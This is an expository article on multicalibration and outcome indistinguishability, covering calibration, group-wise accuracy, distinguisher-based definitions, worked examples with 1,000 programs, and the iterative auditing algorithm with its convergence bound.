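# Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration: predictions that are correct relative to a class of tests

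## Probabilities, tests and bounded computation

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are two definitions from theoretical computer science of what it means for a probability forecast to be correct. Under each definition, a forecast is correct if no test on a given list can distinguish the outcomes it predicts from the outcomes that occur. Both definitions answer an old question about what a probability means. Computer scientists working on algorithmic fairness introduced multicalibration in 2018. Outcome indistinguishability followed in 2020 and takes its central idea from cryptography.

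### Events that happen once

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) opens with a modern version of the question of what a probability means for an event that happens only once. A program might give a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. The patient then either survives or doesn't. Nobody can rerun those five years a hundred times and count the survivals, so it is unclear what the 70% refers to.

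The obvious answer is that 70% of similar patients survive. This works fairly well when the program is given only a few coarse facts, such as the patient's age and the shape of the tumour, because many patients then share one description. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats this estimate as, in effect, the result of using a look-up table, in which the doctors described her as a woman with that mutation and read off the rate for such women.

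People can be similar in many respects. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a life insurer who wants the probability that Alice will die within twelve months. Alice belongs to the group of 65-year-old women with high blood pressure, but also to groups defined by her weight, job, marital status and vaccinations. These groups will generally have different death rates, and the data don't determine which rate is Alice's probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

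Adding detail doesn't help. In Dawid's example of a man named Sam, each further fact shrinks the set of people who match him, until only Sam is left. The frequency in a group of one is 0 or 1, and the insurer learns which too late to use it. Many prediction programs now face this problem from the start, because they take in data as detailed as a patient's genome or a borrower's browsing history. Every case has its own description, so there are no similar cases to count.

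### Nature and the predictor

Dwork and colleagues begin with individual cases. Each case $i$ is described by a string of bits, and an unknown process, which they call Nature, produces its yes-or-no outcome. The probability of a yes under that process is $p^*(i)$. A predictor is a function $p$ that gives each case a number between 0 and 1. This setup applies whether or not outcomes are truly random. If they are not, every $p^*(i)$ is exactly 0 or 1, and forecasters are uncertain only because they lack facts or computing power.

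Roth and colleagues describe two worlds that produce the same sort of weather records, so we can't tell from outcomes alone which one we live in. In the first, the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In the second, God picked half of all days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and never rains on the rest.

The usual way of scoring a predictor doesn't separate them either. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point to the standard decomposition of squared error, where $y$ is the outcome, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

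$$E[(y - p)^2] = E[(p - p^*)^2] + E[(y - p^*)^2]$$

The first term on the right is the predictor's own error and the second is the randomness in Nature. A forecaster who says 1/2 every day scores 1/4 in both rain worlds, and we can observe only this total. In the first world the forecast is perfect and the 1/4 is entirely due to randomness, while in the second it is entirely due to the forecaster's error.

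We can use data to show that a predictor is wrong, even though we can't use it to find $p^*$. Dawid proposes judging forecasts against what happened, without reference to "true probabilities". Roth and colleagues use this approach to reconcile two predictors that disagree substantially on many cases. They take the cases where the first predictor gives a clearly higher number, or those where it gives a clearly lower one, whichever set is larger. The predictors also disagree about the average outcome on that set, which can be measured because the set is large, so at least one of them must turn out wrong. Correcting that predictor on the set lowers its squared error, so the process can repeat only a limited number of times before the two agree almost everywhere. Roth and colleagues note that the predictors may still be far from $p^*$ when they agree.

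### Calibration

Calibration is the oldest test of this kind. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value $v$ it uses, a fraction $v$ of the cases given probability $v$ turn out yes. For example, if a rain forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain.

Calibration makes a forecast safe to act on. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is $v$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-v)$ with an umbrella and $0.9v$ without one, so it makes sense to carry the umbrella whenever $v$ is at least 0.1. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same rule as someone who knew $p^*$, and will incur exactly the average loss that the forecast implies.

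Calibration is a weak standard of correctness, though. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Two calibrated forecasters can also give the same day 60% and 30% without contradiction, because each number is an average over a different set of days. A predictor can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about a subgroup. Suppose 1,000 patients all receive a risk of 20% and 200 of them fall ill, so the predictor is calibrated. If 50 of those patients share some unusual medical history and 25 of the 50 fall ill, their true rate is 50%, which can't be seen from the overall figure.

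*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone with a general method for finding the right reference class could look up each person's probability, including Alice's, and would not need the assurance that calibration offers. Nobody has such a method. The alternative is to check the predictor on many groups at once. Multicalibration does roughly this by requiring calibration within every group on a stated list. How long the list can be depends on how much computation the checking takes.

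### Computing power and what counts as random

Theorists often measure computing power by circuit size. A circuit is a network of elementary logic gates (AND, OR, NOT) that takes bits as input and outputs an answer, and its size is the number of gates. Checking whether two bits are equal takes five gates if built in the obvious way, and comparing two 100-bit strings takes several hundred. A circuit that stores a separate answer for every possible 100-bit string needs roughly $2^{100}$ gates (about $10^{30}$), which is too many to ever build. In this literature, "small" and "efficient" refer to circuits well within the size that could be built.

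Goldreich (2000), in *Pseudorandomness*, uses a coin flip to explain why computing power matters to probability. Alice flips a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If he guesses before the flip, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the result, but he still does no better because he can't measure that motion accurately. Precise instruments don't help if he has no time to process their readings. He can hope to do better only if the instruments feed a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion. Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to the observer's information and computing resources.

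Cryptographers turned this into a definition. Take two sources, $X$ and $Y$, that produce strings of bits. A distinguisher is an algorithm $A$ that receives one string and accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the gap between its two acceptance rates:

$$|\Pr[A(X) = 1] - \Pr[A(Y) = 1]|$$

If every circuit up to size $s$ has an advantage of at most some small number $\varepsilon$, the two sources count as the same for any observer of that size. This is computational indistinguishability. (Goldreich states it for algorithms whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the string, and asks that the advantage shrink faster than one over any polynomial. The version with circuits puts explicit numbers on both.)

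Two very different sources can satisfy this definition. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is an efficient program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If it stretches 100 bits to 200, it has at most $2^{100}$ different outputs out of $2^{200}$ possible strings, so it can't produce nearly all of them. An observer with unlimited computing power could list the possible outputs and almost always distinguish the generator from a truly random source, but a small circuit may do barely better than guessing. Goldreich reports that such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The popular candidates for one-way functions rest on conjectures, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and nobody has proved that any of them is one-way.

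### Fixed outcomes that look like coin flips

Dwork and colleagues apply the idea to prediction with an example that recurs throughout the debate. Suppose half of all cases are certain to come out yes and the other half no. If the two halves are easy to tell apart, a predictor can learn to separate them. But if no efficient observer can guess which half a case belongs to noticeably better than chance, then predicting 1/2 for every case is the best account of Nature that anyone with limited computing power can give.

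No efficient observer can refute the prediction of 1/2, either. Suppose a distinguisher sees a case together with either its real outcome or a fair coin flip, and accepts real outcomes more often than coin flips. A guesser can then predict outcomes by running the distinguisher on the case twice, once with "yes" and once with "no". If the distinguisher accepts exactly one of the two, the guesser picks that one, and otherwise it flips a coin. Its success rate exceeds 1/2 by exactly the difference between the distinguisher's acceptance rates on real outcomes and on coin flips. (If the distinguisher accepts real outcomes less often, the guesser reverses its guesses.) The guesser needs about twice as many gates as the distinguisher, so if no small circuit can guess better than chance, no circuit of about half that size can distinguish real outcomes from coin flips. Memorising past outcomes won't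 help much, since there are $2^{100}$ equally likely descriptions and the next case is almost certainly a new one.

Yet the predictor is off by 1/2 on every case. Dwork and colleagues say their results show that one can learn an "incorrect" model whose faults efficient inspection can't detect. Much of the disagreement is about whether this is a triumph or a warning.

A claim that a predictor is accurate or well validated leaves open who looked for errors and how hard. A claim that no circuit of size $s$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ specifies the class of tests against which the predictor is correct. The guarantee doesn't cover tests outside that class, such as circuits with more gates or tests that use information beyond the description the predictor sees. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine who will repay a loan.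 A person who collects a few further facts may therefore, with little effort, find errors in a predictor that no computation on the genome could have faulted.

### Evaluators under pressure

A predictor serves as an evaluator when its output is used to score or select someone else's work. It might estimate the probability that a submitted proof is valid or that a bridge design will hold. An optimizer is a process that searches for work the evaluator will score highly. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure under this sort of pressure may stop tracking what it measured. For example, schools judged by exam results can raise the results without teaching anyone more.

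The example of the two halves shows how this could happen even to an evaluator that fully meets its guarantee. An optimizer with enough computing power to separate the halves could submit only work that is certain to fail, perhaps because it is easier to produce, and every piece would still score 1/2. The guarantee would still hold, because it covers only cases drawn from Nature's distribution, and the optimizer has changed which cases are submitted. The natural remedy is to enlarge the class of tests until it includes whatever the optimizer can compute, but whether that can work and what it would require are disputed.

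There are four main views. The most favourable is that the standard is right for bounded users, because people who could never detect an error have no use for a stricter one, and a fairly simple predictor can meet this one however complicated Nature is. A sceptical view comes from sequential forecasting, where Nature and a forecaster move in turn each day. Theorists have proved that a forecaster can pass demanding tests while knowing nothing about the process behind the outcomes, which suggests that passing tests does not show knowledge. Other critics think that accuracy measured against a list of predictors is the wrong aim, and that a longer list would not fix this. The last view is that an evaluator can be built to match one particular optimizer, fixed in advance, without having to withstand all of them.

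## What multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability require

All four views are about the same definitions, which are easier to follow with an example. Suppose people submit 1,000 computer programs, and an evaluator gives each one a probability that it is correct. There are 500 long programs, of which 200 are correct, and 500 short programs, of which 400 are correct. Each program is either correct or not, so $p^*(i)$ is 1 for 600 programs and 0 for the other 400.

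An evaluator that gives 0.6 to every program is perfectly calibrated, because 600 of the 1,000 are correct, but its prediction is on average 0.2 too high for long programs and 0.2 too low for short ones.

### Accuracy within groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues 2017, published 2018), which introduced multicalibration, gives an example of the harm this sort of averaging can do. A bank predicts who will repay a mortgage. If people in some community are on average unlikely to repay, a learning algorithm may concentrate on everyone else, where there is more money to be made, and give the whole community one low probability. If that number is the community's true average, the predictions are calibrated within the community, but the bank still turns away members who would have repaid. To detect this, someone has to check the creditworthy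 members as a separate group.

The simplest condition on groups is multiaccuracy. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of groups, where each group $S$ is a set of cases, and let $\alpha$ be a small tolerance. A predictor $p$ is $(\mathcal{C}, \alpha)$-multiaccurate if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\big|\,E[p^*(i) \mid i \in S] - E[p(i) \mid i \in S]\,\big| \le \alpha$$

where $E[\,\cdot \mid i \in S]$ is the average over cases drawn at random from $S$. Nobody can observe $p^*$ on a single case, but its average over $S$ is just the rate of yes outcomes in $S$, which an auditor can estimate from records. (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues called this condition "multi-AE", for "accurate in expectation". Later papers call it multiaccuracy.)

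If $\mathcal{C}$ contains the groups of long and short programs, the evaluator that gives 0.6 to everything is off by 0.2 on both groups. An evaluator that gives 0.4 to long programs and 0.8 to short ones is right on both.

Multiaccuracy still allows some bad predictors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a group in which everyone's probability is 1/2, and a predictor that assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average prediction is right, but the predictor assigns different values to people with the same probability. Similarly, suppose an evaluator gives 0.8 to every short program, 1 to 200 long programs picked at random, and 0 to the other 300 long programs. The average prediction for long programs is still 0.4. Because the picks are random, though, only about 80 of the 200 programs marked as certain to work do work, and so do about 120 of the 300 marked as certain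 to fail.

Multicalibration rules this out by checking each predicted value separately. A predictor is $(\mathcal{C}, \alpha)$-multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every value $v$ that it gives to a non-negligible share of $S$,

$$\big|\,E[p^*(i) \mid i \in S,\ p(i) = v] - v\,\big| \le \alpha$$

Among the long programs that received a 1, the true rate is about 0.4, so the evaluator with the random picks misses by 0.6.

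A value is "non-negligible" if the predictor gives it to at least $\alpha/m$ of $S$, where $m$ is the number of different values the predictor uses on $S$. The condition ignores all other values, which together cover at most a fraction $\alpha$ of $S$. Without this exemption, a learner would have to get the rate right even in subsets too small for a reasonable amount of data to give a reliable estimate.

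The condition bounds the average error within each slice, however small the slice. A looser version would bound each slice's total error divided by the number of cases in the population, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a predictor could satisfy it by using many different values. For example, an evaluator could randomly assign the 1,000 programs to 100 different values, ten programs to each. Ten programs can contribute at most 10/1,000, so every slice would be within a tolerance of 0.01 even though the predictions are random.

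### Which groups count

The strength of both conditions depends on $\mathcal{C}$. Suppose an auditor later finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed a pattern, or those people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues judge the predictor on every group that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand, and on no others. Each group in $\mathcal{C}$ therefore has a small circuit that computes whether a case belongs to it from the case's description. $\mathcal{C}$ might contain every group that can be defined by four attributes, or every group that can be defined by a small decision tree. The groups can overlap, and they don't have to correspond to race, sex or any other legally protected category.

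They give an example of a complaint that this rule excludes. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and gives city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A objects that her sunny days were just as sunny as B's, yet the forecast for them was much gloomier. That is true, but nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance. Similarly, "the long programs that work" is a group in $\mathcal{C}$ only if some circuit of the permitted size can recognise those programs.

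If $\mathcal{C}$ contained every possible set of cases, only predictors very close to $p^*$ would qualify, and no one could learn such a predictor from a small sample. Multicalibration is a compromise between checking every possible set and checking a handful of large groups.

### Outcome indistinguishability

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) replaces groups with distinguishers. Draw a case $i$ from Nature's distribution. A distinguisher $A$ receives $i$ together with an outcome, which is either the real outcome $y^*$ or a simulated outcome $\tilde{y}$. The simulated outcome is the result of a coin flip that comes up yes with probability $p(i)$. The cases come from the same distribution either way, so only the outcomes can give the predictor away. For a class of distinguishers $\mathcal{A}$ and a number $\varepsilon > 0$, the predictor is $(\mathcal{A}, \varepsilon)$-outcome indistinguishable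 if, for every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(i, y^*) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{y}) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $A(\cdot) = 1$ means that $A$ accepts. Accepting is not a mark of approval. All that matters is whether the two acceptance rates match, and a predictor fails just as badly if $A$ accepts its simulated outcomes too often as if $A$ accepts them too rarely.

One distinguisher accepts when a program is long and the outcome is "correct". On real outcomes, it accepts 200 times in 1,000, a rate of 0.2. Half the programs are long, so if the evaluator predicts 0.6 for every program, the rate on simulated outcomes is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The distinguisher's advantage is then $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. If the evaluator predicts 0.4 for long programs and 0.8 for short ones, the simulated rate is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and the advantage is zero.

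An auditor with an advantage of 0.1 on one program can do much better with many. In a fresh batch of 1,000 programs, about 200 would be long and correct if the outcomes were real, and about 300 if they came from the 0.6 evaluator. Chance moves these counts by only about 14 either way, so the auditor would almost never mistake one source of outcomes for the other.

Dwork and colleagues bound how fast this power can grow. Their argument replaces the real outcomes in a batch of $m$ cases with simulated ones, one case at a time. If an auditor can tell the all-real batch from the all-simulated batch with advantage $\varepsilon$, at least one of the $m$ replacements must contribute at least $\varepsilon/m$ of it, and someone could use that replacement to tell a single real outcome from a simulated one. So if no distinguisher has an advantage above $\varepsilon/m$ on one case, none has an advantage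 above $\varepsilon$ on $m$ cases, provided the class is rich enough to fill in the rest of the batch. For example, keeping the advantage below 0.0001 on one program keeps it below 0.1 on 1,000 programs.

The definition does not specify the class of distinguishers $\mathcal{A}$. Theorists usually take $\mathcal{A}$ to be all circuits up to some size, but an auditor can also learn a distinguisher from data. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains a distinguisher on held-out examples and tests the classifier against it.

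### The medical board

So far the distinguisher has seen only a case and an outcome. Dwork and colleagues also consider distinguishers that see more of the predictor, and they explain the differences with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either what happened or what the program's predictions generated, and it tries to tell which. There are four levels of access:

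- With no access, the board sees the files and the outcomes but none of the program's predictions.
- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for each patient whose file it receives.
- With oracle access, it can run the program on any patient it likes, including patients who aren't in the sample. It might check how the program treats people similar to the one in the file.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

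Each level demands at least as much of the predictor as the one before, because a board that sees a prediction can ignore it, a board with oracle access can get the current patient's prediction with one query, and a board with the code can run it to answer any query. The number of gates needed to run the code grows at least in proportion to the number in the predictor, so at this level the definition lets distinguishers grow with the length of the code.

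Oracle access is more powerful because the board can choose its queries after reading the file. Suppose instead that the board may query the program freely before any files arrive, but then loses access and keeps only a short note of what it learned. Dwork and colleagues prove that such a board is no stronger than one with sample access. For every note the board could have written, there is a sample-access distinguisher with that note built in. If none of these distinguishers can tell the predictor's outcomes from real ones, the board can't either.

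They think this matters for courts that use risk scores. An auditor who sees only past predictions can't run some of the tests that an equally fast auditor could run by querying the program, so they argue that auditors should get at least oracle access. But a predictor that passes tests that use oracle or code access may have to be far larger, as a later section discusses.

### From groups to distinguishers and back

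Multiaccuracy and no-access OI are two ways of writing nearly the same condition. To turn a group into a distinguisher, let $A_S$ accept when the case is in $S$ and the outcome is yes. "Long and correct" was the distinguisher for the group of long programs. Its advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[i \in S,\ y^* = 1] - \Pr[i \in S,\ \tilde{y} = 1]\big| = \Pr[i \in S] \cdot \big|E[p^*(i) \mid i \in S] - E[p(i) \mid i \in S]\big|$$

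which is the group's share of all cases times the predictor's average error on the group. For the evaluator that gives 0.6 to everything, this is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, as before.

In the other direction, a distinguisher $A$ becomes two sets. One contains the cases that $A$ accepts when the outcome is yes, and the other contains the cases that it accepts when the outcome is no:

$$S_{A,1} = \{i : A(i, 1) = 1\}, \qquad S_{A,0} = \{i : A(i, 0) = 1\}$$

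If a case has probability $q$ of a yes, $A$ accepts it with probability $q\,A(i,1) + (1-q)\,A(i,0)$. Substituting $p^*(i)$ and then $p(i)$ for $q$, and subtracting, shows that the advantage is the absolute value of

$$E\big[(p^*(i) - p(i)) \cdot (A(i,1) - A(i,0))\big]$$

A case contributes only if $A$'s answer depends on the outcome, because otherwise the second factor is zero. The advantage is therefore at most the predictor's average error on $S_{A,1}$ plus its average error on $S_{A,0}$, each multiplied by that set's share of the cases. So a predictor accurate to within $\varepsilon/2$ on both sets keeps $A$'s advantage below $\varepsilon$.

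One distinguisher has two sets, long programs, which it accepts when they are correct, and short programs, which it accepts when they are wrong. It accepts 300 of the 1,000 real outcomes, a rate of 0.3. If the evaluator gives every program 0.6, the distinguisher accepts simulated outcomes at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. The advantage of 0.2 equals the sum of the two weighted errors, $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2$.

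Neither translation adds much computation. $A_S$ needs only one more gate than the circuit that recognises $S$, and $A$ itself recognises $S_{A,1}$ and $S_{A,0}$ once the outcome input is fixed. Bounding the size of the distinguishers is therefore nearly the same as bounding the size of the circuits that define the groups. This is why *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) can give the collection of groups much the same role as the class of distinguishers.

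Sample-access OI corresponds to multicalibration in the same way. A distinguisher that takes the prediction as input can pick out a slice of a group, such as the long programs that received a 1. The evaluator from earlier gave 1 to 200 long programs at random and 0 to the other 300. The distinguisher "long and correct" accepts 0.2 of both real and simulated outcomes, so it has no advantage. The distinguisher "long, correct and given a 1" accepts about 80 real outcomes in 1,000 and 200 simulated ones, so its advantage is about 0.12.

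To make this exact, Dwork and colleagues round the predictions to $m$ evenly spaced values. Each group yields $m$ distinguishers, one per value, and each distinguisher yields $2m$ sets, one per combination of value and outcome. A predictor that is multicalibrated to within $\varepsilon/4$ on those sets is OI to within $\varepsilon$. Half of $\varepsilon$ accounts for errors in the slices that multicalibration checks, and the other half accounts for the thin slices that it ignores.

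Ordinary calibration is outcome indistinguishability with distinguishers that can see the prediction and the outcome but not the case itself. Gopalan and Hu build their survey around this interpretation.

### Small groups

Converting OI into a guarantee about groups gives a looser bound for small groups, because a distinguisher's advantage is the error on the group multiplied by the group's share of all cases, while multiaccuracy bounds the error itself. Suppose ten of the 500 long programs are in an obscure programming language and all ten are wrong. An evaluator that gives 0.4 to long programs is off by 0.4 on this group, but the distinguisher "obscure language and correct" has an advantage of only $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004$. An OI guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ does not rule out this error. It puts no limit on the error for any group that makes up less than 1% of cases, since even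 an error of 1 would give an advantage below 0.01.

If the smallest group in $\mathcal{C}$ makes up a fraction $\gamma$ of the cases, Dwork and colleagues show that multiaccuracy to within $\alpha$ follows from no-access OI with $\varepsilon = \alpha\gamma$. Multicalibration to within $\alpha$ needs sample-access OI with $\varepsilon = \alpha^2\gamma/m$. This $\varepsilon$ is smaller because multicalibration must hold on slices as small as a fraction $\alpha/m$ of a group, and the group may be only a fraction $\gamma$ of the population. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $m = 10$ predicted values, multiaccuracy requires $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and multicalibration requires $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

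Some later papers avoid the conversion by changing the definition. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, call a predictor multicalibrated if

$$\big|E[c(i, p(i)) \cdot (y^* - p(i))]\big| \le \alpha$$

for every function $c$ in some class, where $c$ takes values between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 on the long programs that received a 0.4 and 0 elsewhere, this checks that slice. The formula is convenient because it matches a distinguisher's advantage directly, but it no longer divides by the size of the slice. A reader who sees "multicalibrated to within 0.01" needs to know which definition it refers to, since under this one the ten programs in the obscure language would again go unnoticed.

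### What the definitions do not promise

An evaluator that predicts 0.4 for long programs and 0.8 for short ones passes every test that depends only on length, correctness and its own prediction. Its predictions still differ from $p^*$ by 0.4 on average, because each program's true probability is 0 or 1. Predicting 0.6 for every program gives an average difference of 0.48, so getting the two groups exactly right closes only a small part of the gap to $p^*$.

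Dwork and colleagues consider a stricter definition that would close it. In prediction indistinguishability, as they call it, the outcome is always real, and the distinguisher receives either Nature's probability $p^*(i)$ or the predictor's $p(i)$. One simple distinguisher rejects with a probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the number it received. When it receives $p^*$ for the programs, it never rejects, because $p^*$ is 1 for programs that work and 0 for the rest. When it receives the evaluator's predictions of 0.4 and 0.8, it rejects 40% of the time, which is the evaluator's average error. Dwork and colleagues prove that if $p^*$ is close to 0 or 1 on nearly all cases, a predictor can satisfy this distinguisher only by being close to $p^*$ itself. That is usually impossible, and nobody could run the test anyway, since it needs $p^*$ as an input.

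The definitions also don't guarantee anything about a particular case. An evaluator may give a long program a score of 0.4 even though its author knows that it works. As with two calibrated forecasters, another evaluator with a different list of groups, perhaps based on the author's experience, could give the same program 0.7 and still satisfy its own guarantee. A longer list reduces the room for such disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

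The definitions also don't require predictions to pass tests outside the class. Suppose 100 of the long programs don't compile, meaning that the computer can't turn them into something it can run, and that no distinguisher in the class can check this. The evaluator gives these programs 0.4 although none of them works, and its guarantee still holds. If someone adds a distinguisher that accepts when a program doesn't compile and its outcome is "correct", it accepts no real outcomes and 4% of simulated ones. To reduce that advantage to zero, the evaluator has to give those 100 programs 0 and raise the other 400 long programs to 0.5 to stay accurate on long programs overall. Adding a distinguisher that could run each program and verify its answers would push the scores towards 0 and 1.

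Finally, both guarantees are relative to the recorded outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration doesn't address unfairness in the data. If past discrimination lowered a community's income, a multicalibrated predictor will predict lower chances of repayment for its members. If the only attribute available is membership of the community, no circuit can pick out its creditworthy members, so multicalibration doesn't help them.

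### Outcomes beyond yes and no

*Beyond Bernoulli* extends OI from outcomes with two possible values (Bernoulli outcomes) to outcomes such as a program's running time. In the most demanding version, the model gives each case a full probability distribution over outcomes, and distinguishers compare real outcomes with draws from it. Restricting the distributions to a fixed family, such as bell curves with a predicted mean and variance, makes the model simpler, but if real outcomes don't follow a bell curve, some efficient distinguisher may always be able to detect the difference. A predictor can also give only a statistic, such as the mean, and count as OI if at least one full model with those means passes every distinguisher's test. Passing all the tests with one model is harder than passing each with a different model. For example, suppose real outcomes never exceed 1/2 and are at most 1/4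 half the time, and the predictor gives a mean of 1/2. A model that always produces 1/2 passes the test "at most 1/2", and a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 passes the test "at most 1/4". No model with mean 1/2 passes both, because outcomes that never exceed 1/2 can average 1/2 only if they always equal 1/2, and then they are never at most 1/4.

OI still matches multicalibration for distinguishers that respond to outcomes only through the predicted statistic, provided that the statistic's average over the cases in a group equals its value for the group's pooled outcomes. Variances, unlike means, lack this property. If half of a group always scores 0 and the other half always scores 1, every case has a variance of zero, but the pooled outcomes have a variance of 1/4. Checking variances only among cases with the same predicted mean avoids this problem. Dwork and colleagues show that some such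 step is necessary, since a predictor that gives every case a variance of zero can otherwise pass. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for producing OI models of numbers, categories and vectors when cases arrive one after another, by reducing the task to multicalibration in many dimensions.

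## The case that a simple predictor can serve every bounded user

Dwork and colleagues consider a person with limited computing power. Suppose no computation that this person can run distinguishes the outcomes a model predicts from the outcomes that occur. If Nature began to draw outcomes from the model instead of $p^*$, the person wouldn't notice. Even a scientist who believes that no simple model could capture Nature could not refute this one by observation. Here a simple random model replaces a Nature that may follow complicated deterministic laws, whereas in work on pseudorandomness a simple deterministic program replaces true randomness.

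The argument also applies to users who act on a forecast. Suppose a user follows some rule and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 on each case. The user can turn this loss into a test by accepting each case with probability equal to the loss. The test's advantage then equals the gap between the average loss on real outcomes and the average loss on outcomes simulated from the predictor. If the class of tests includes this one, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, so the user can estimate from the predictor alone how well the rule will do.

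Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor can pass the tests without being as complicated as Nature, at least when the tests' only access to the predictor is its prediction on the sampled case. If it had to be that complicated, this approach would be of little use.

### Auditing and updating

Their proof is an algorithm, which extends the one that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues devised for multicalibration. It has four steps:

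1. Give every case the probability 1/2.
2. Look for a distinguisher in the class whose acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If there isn't one, stop.
3. Take the cases where the distinguisher accepts one outcome and rejects the other. If it accepts real outcomes more often than simulated ones, shift the prediction on those cases by $\varepsilon$ towards the outcome it accepts. If it accepts them less often, shift by $\varepsilon$ away from that outcome. Cut off any prediction that would fall below 0 or rise above 1.
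4. Return to step 2 with the new predictor.

In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the evaluator starts by predicting that each program is correct with probability 1/2. One distinguisher from the previous section accepts long programs when they are correct and short programs when they are wrong. It accepts real outcomes at a rate of 0.3 and simulated ones at a rate of 0.5. Its advantage of 0.2 exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the evaluator fails the audit. Because the distinguisher accepts simulated outcomes too often, the update makes the outcomes it accepts less likely, lowering the predictions for long programs to 0.4 and raising those for short programs to 0.6.

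The simulated rate is now 0.4, and the advantage has fallen to 0.1. No other test based on length has an advantage above 0.1, so if the class contains only such tests, the algorithm stops. The predictor still assigns 0.6 to short programs, although 80% of them work, because an error of 0.2 on half the cases is within the tolerance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm continues in smaller steps. If it uses the same distinguisher ten times and then "short and correct" 18 times, it stops after 28 updates, with long programs at 0.40 and short programs at 0.78.

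The algorithm always stops, because each update brings the predictor closer to $p^*$. For a distinguisher $A$, let $\delta(i) = A(i,1) - A(i,0)$, which is 1, 0 or −1. The earlier formula for the advantage, without the absolute value, is $\Delta = E[(p^*(i) - p(i))\,\delta(i)]$. Suppose $\Delta > \varepsilon$, so that the new predictor is $p' = p + \varepsilon\delta$. Expanding the squares gives

$$E[(p^* - p)^2] - E[(p^* - p')^2] = 2\varepsilon\Delta - \varepsilon^2 E[\delta^2] \ge 2\varepsilon\Delta - \varepsilon^2 > \varepsilon^2$$

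If $\Delta$ is below $-\varepsilon$, the shift has the opposite sign and the calculation is the same. Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 never increases their distance from $p^*$, since $p^*$ lies in that range.

Each update therefore lowers the mean squared distance to $p^*$ by at least $\varepsilon^2$. The distance starts at no more than 1/4, because no probability is further than 1/2 from 1/2, and it can't go below zero. So there are at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ updates, which is 25 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2,500 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. (Dwork and colleagues shift by half the measured advantage, which lowers the distance by at least $3\varepsilon^2/4$, and they state the number of updates only as being of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. The fixed shift of $\varepsilon$ gives rounder numbers from the same inequality.)

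In the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the distance starts at exactly 0.25, because every program's true probability is 0 or 1. The single update lowers it to 0.22. An auditor can run the algorithm without knowing $p^*$, because step 2 needs only acceptance rates, which the auditor can estimate from records. The distance to $p^*$ is needed only to count the updates. The auditor can still observe progress, because the squared error on recorded outcomes falls by the same amount as the distance.

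*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the update rule above can be replaced by any rule with a "no-regret" guarantee. It treats the prediction on each case as a player's move in a repeated game, where the player's loss in each round is the current distinguisher's answer. The guarantee is that after $T$ rounds the player's average loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. One such fixed choice is always to play the real outcome. If the algorithm ran for $T$ rounds, every distinguisher it found would have an advantage above $\varepsilon$, so the player's average loss would exceed that of this fixed choice by more than $\varepsilon$. This would contradict the guarantee, so the algorithm must stop before $T$ rounds. Rules that multiply the predictions suit problems with many possible outcomes,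 while rules that add to them, like the one above, work better with a poor starting guess.

### The size of the predictor

The finished predictor stores the list of updates. To predict a new case, it starts from 1/2 and applies each update in turn. Each update uses two copies of a distinguisher, one with the outcome fixed to yes and one with it fixed to no, plus some gates to scale the result, add it to the current prediction and keep the prediction between 0 and 1. If each distinguisher has at most $s$ gates and the arithmetic uses at most $s$ more, each update adds at most $3s$ gates.

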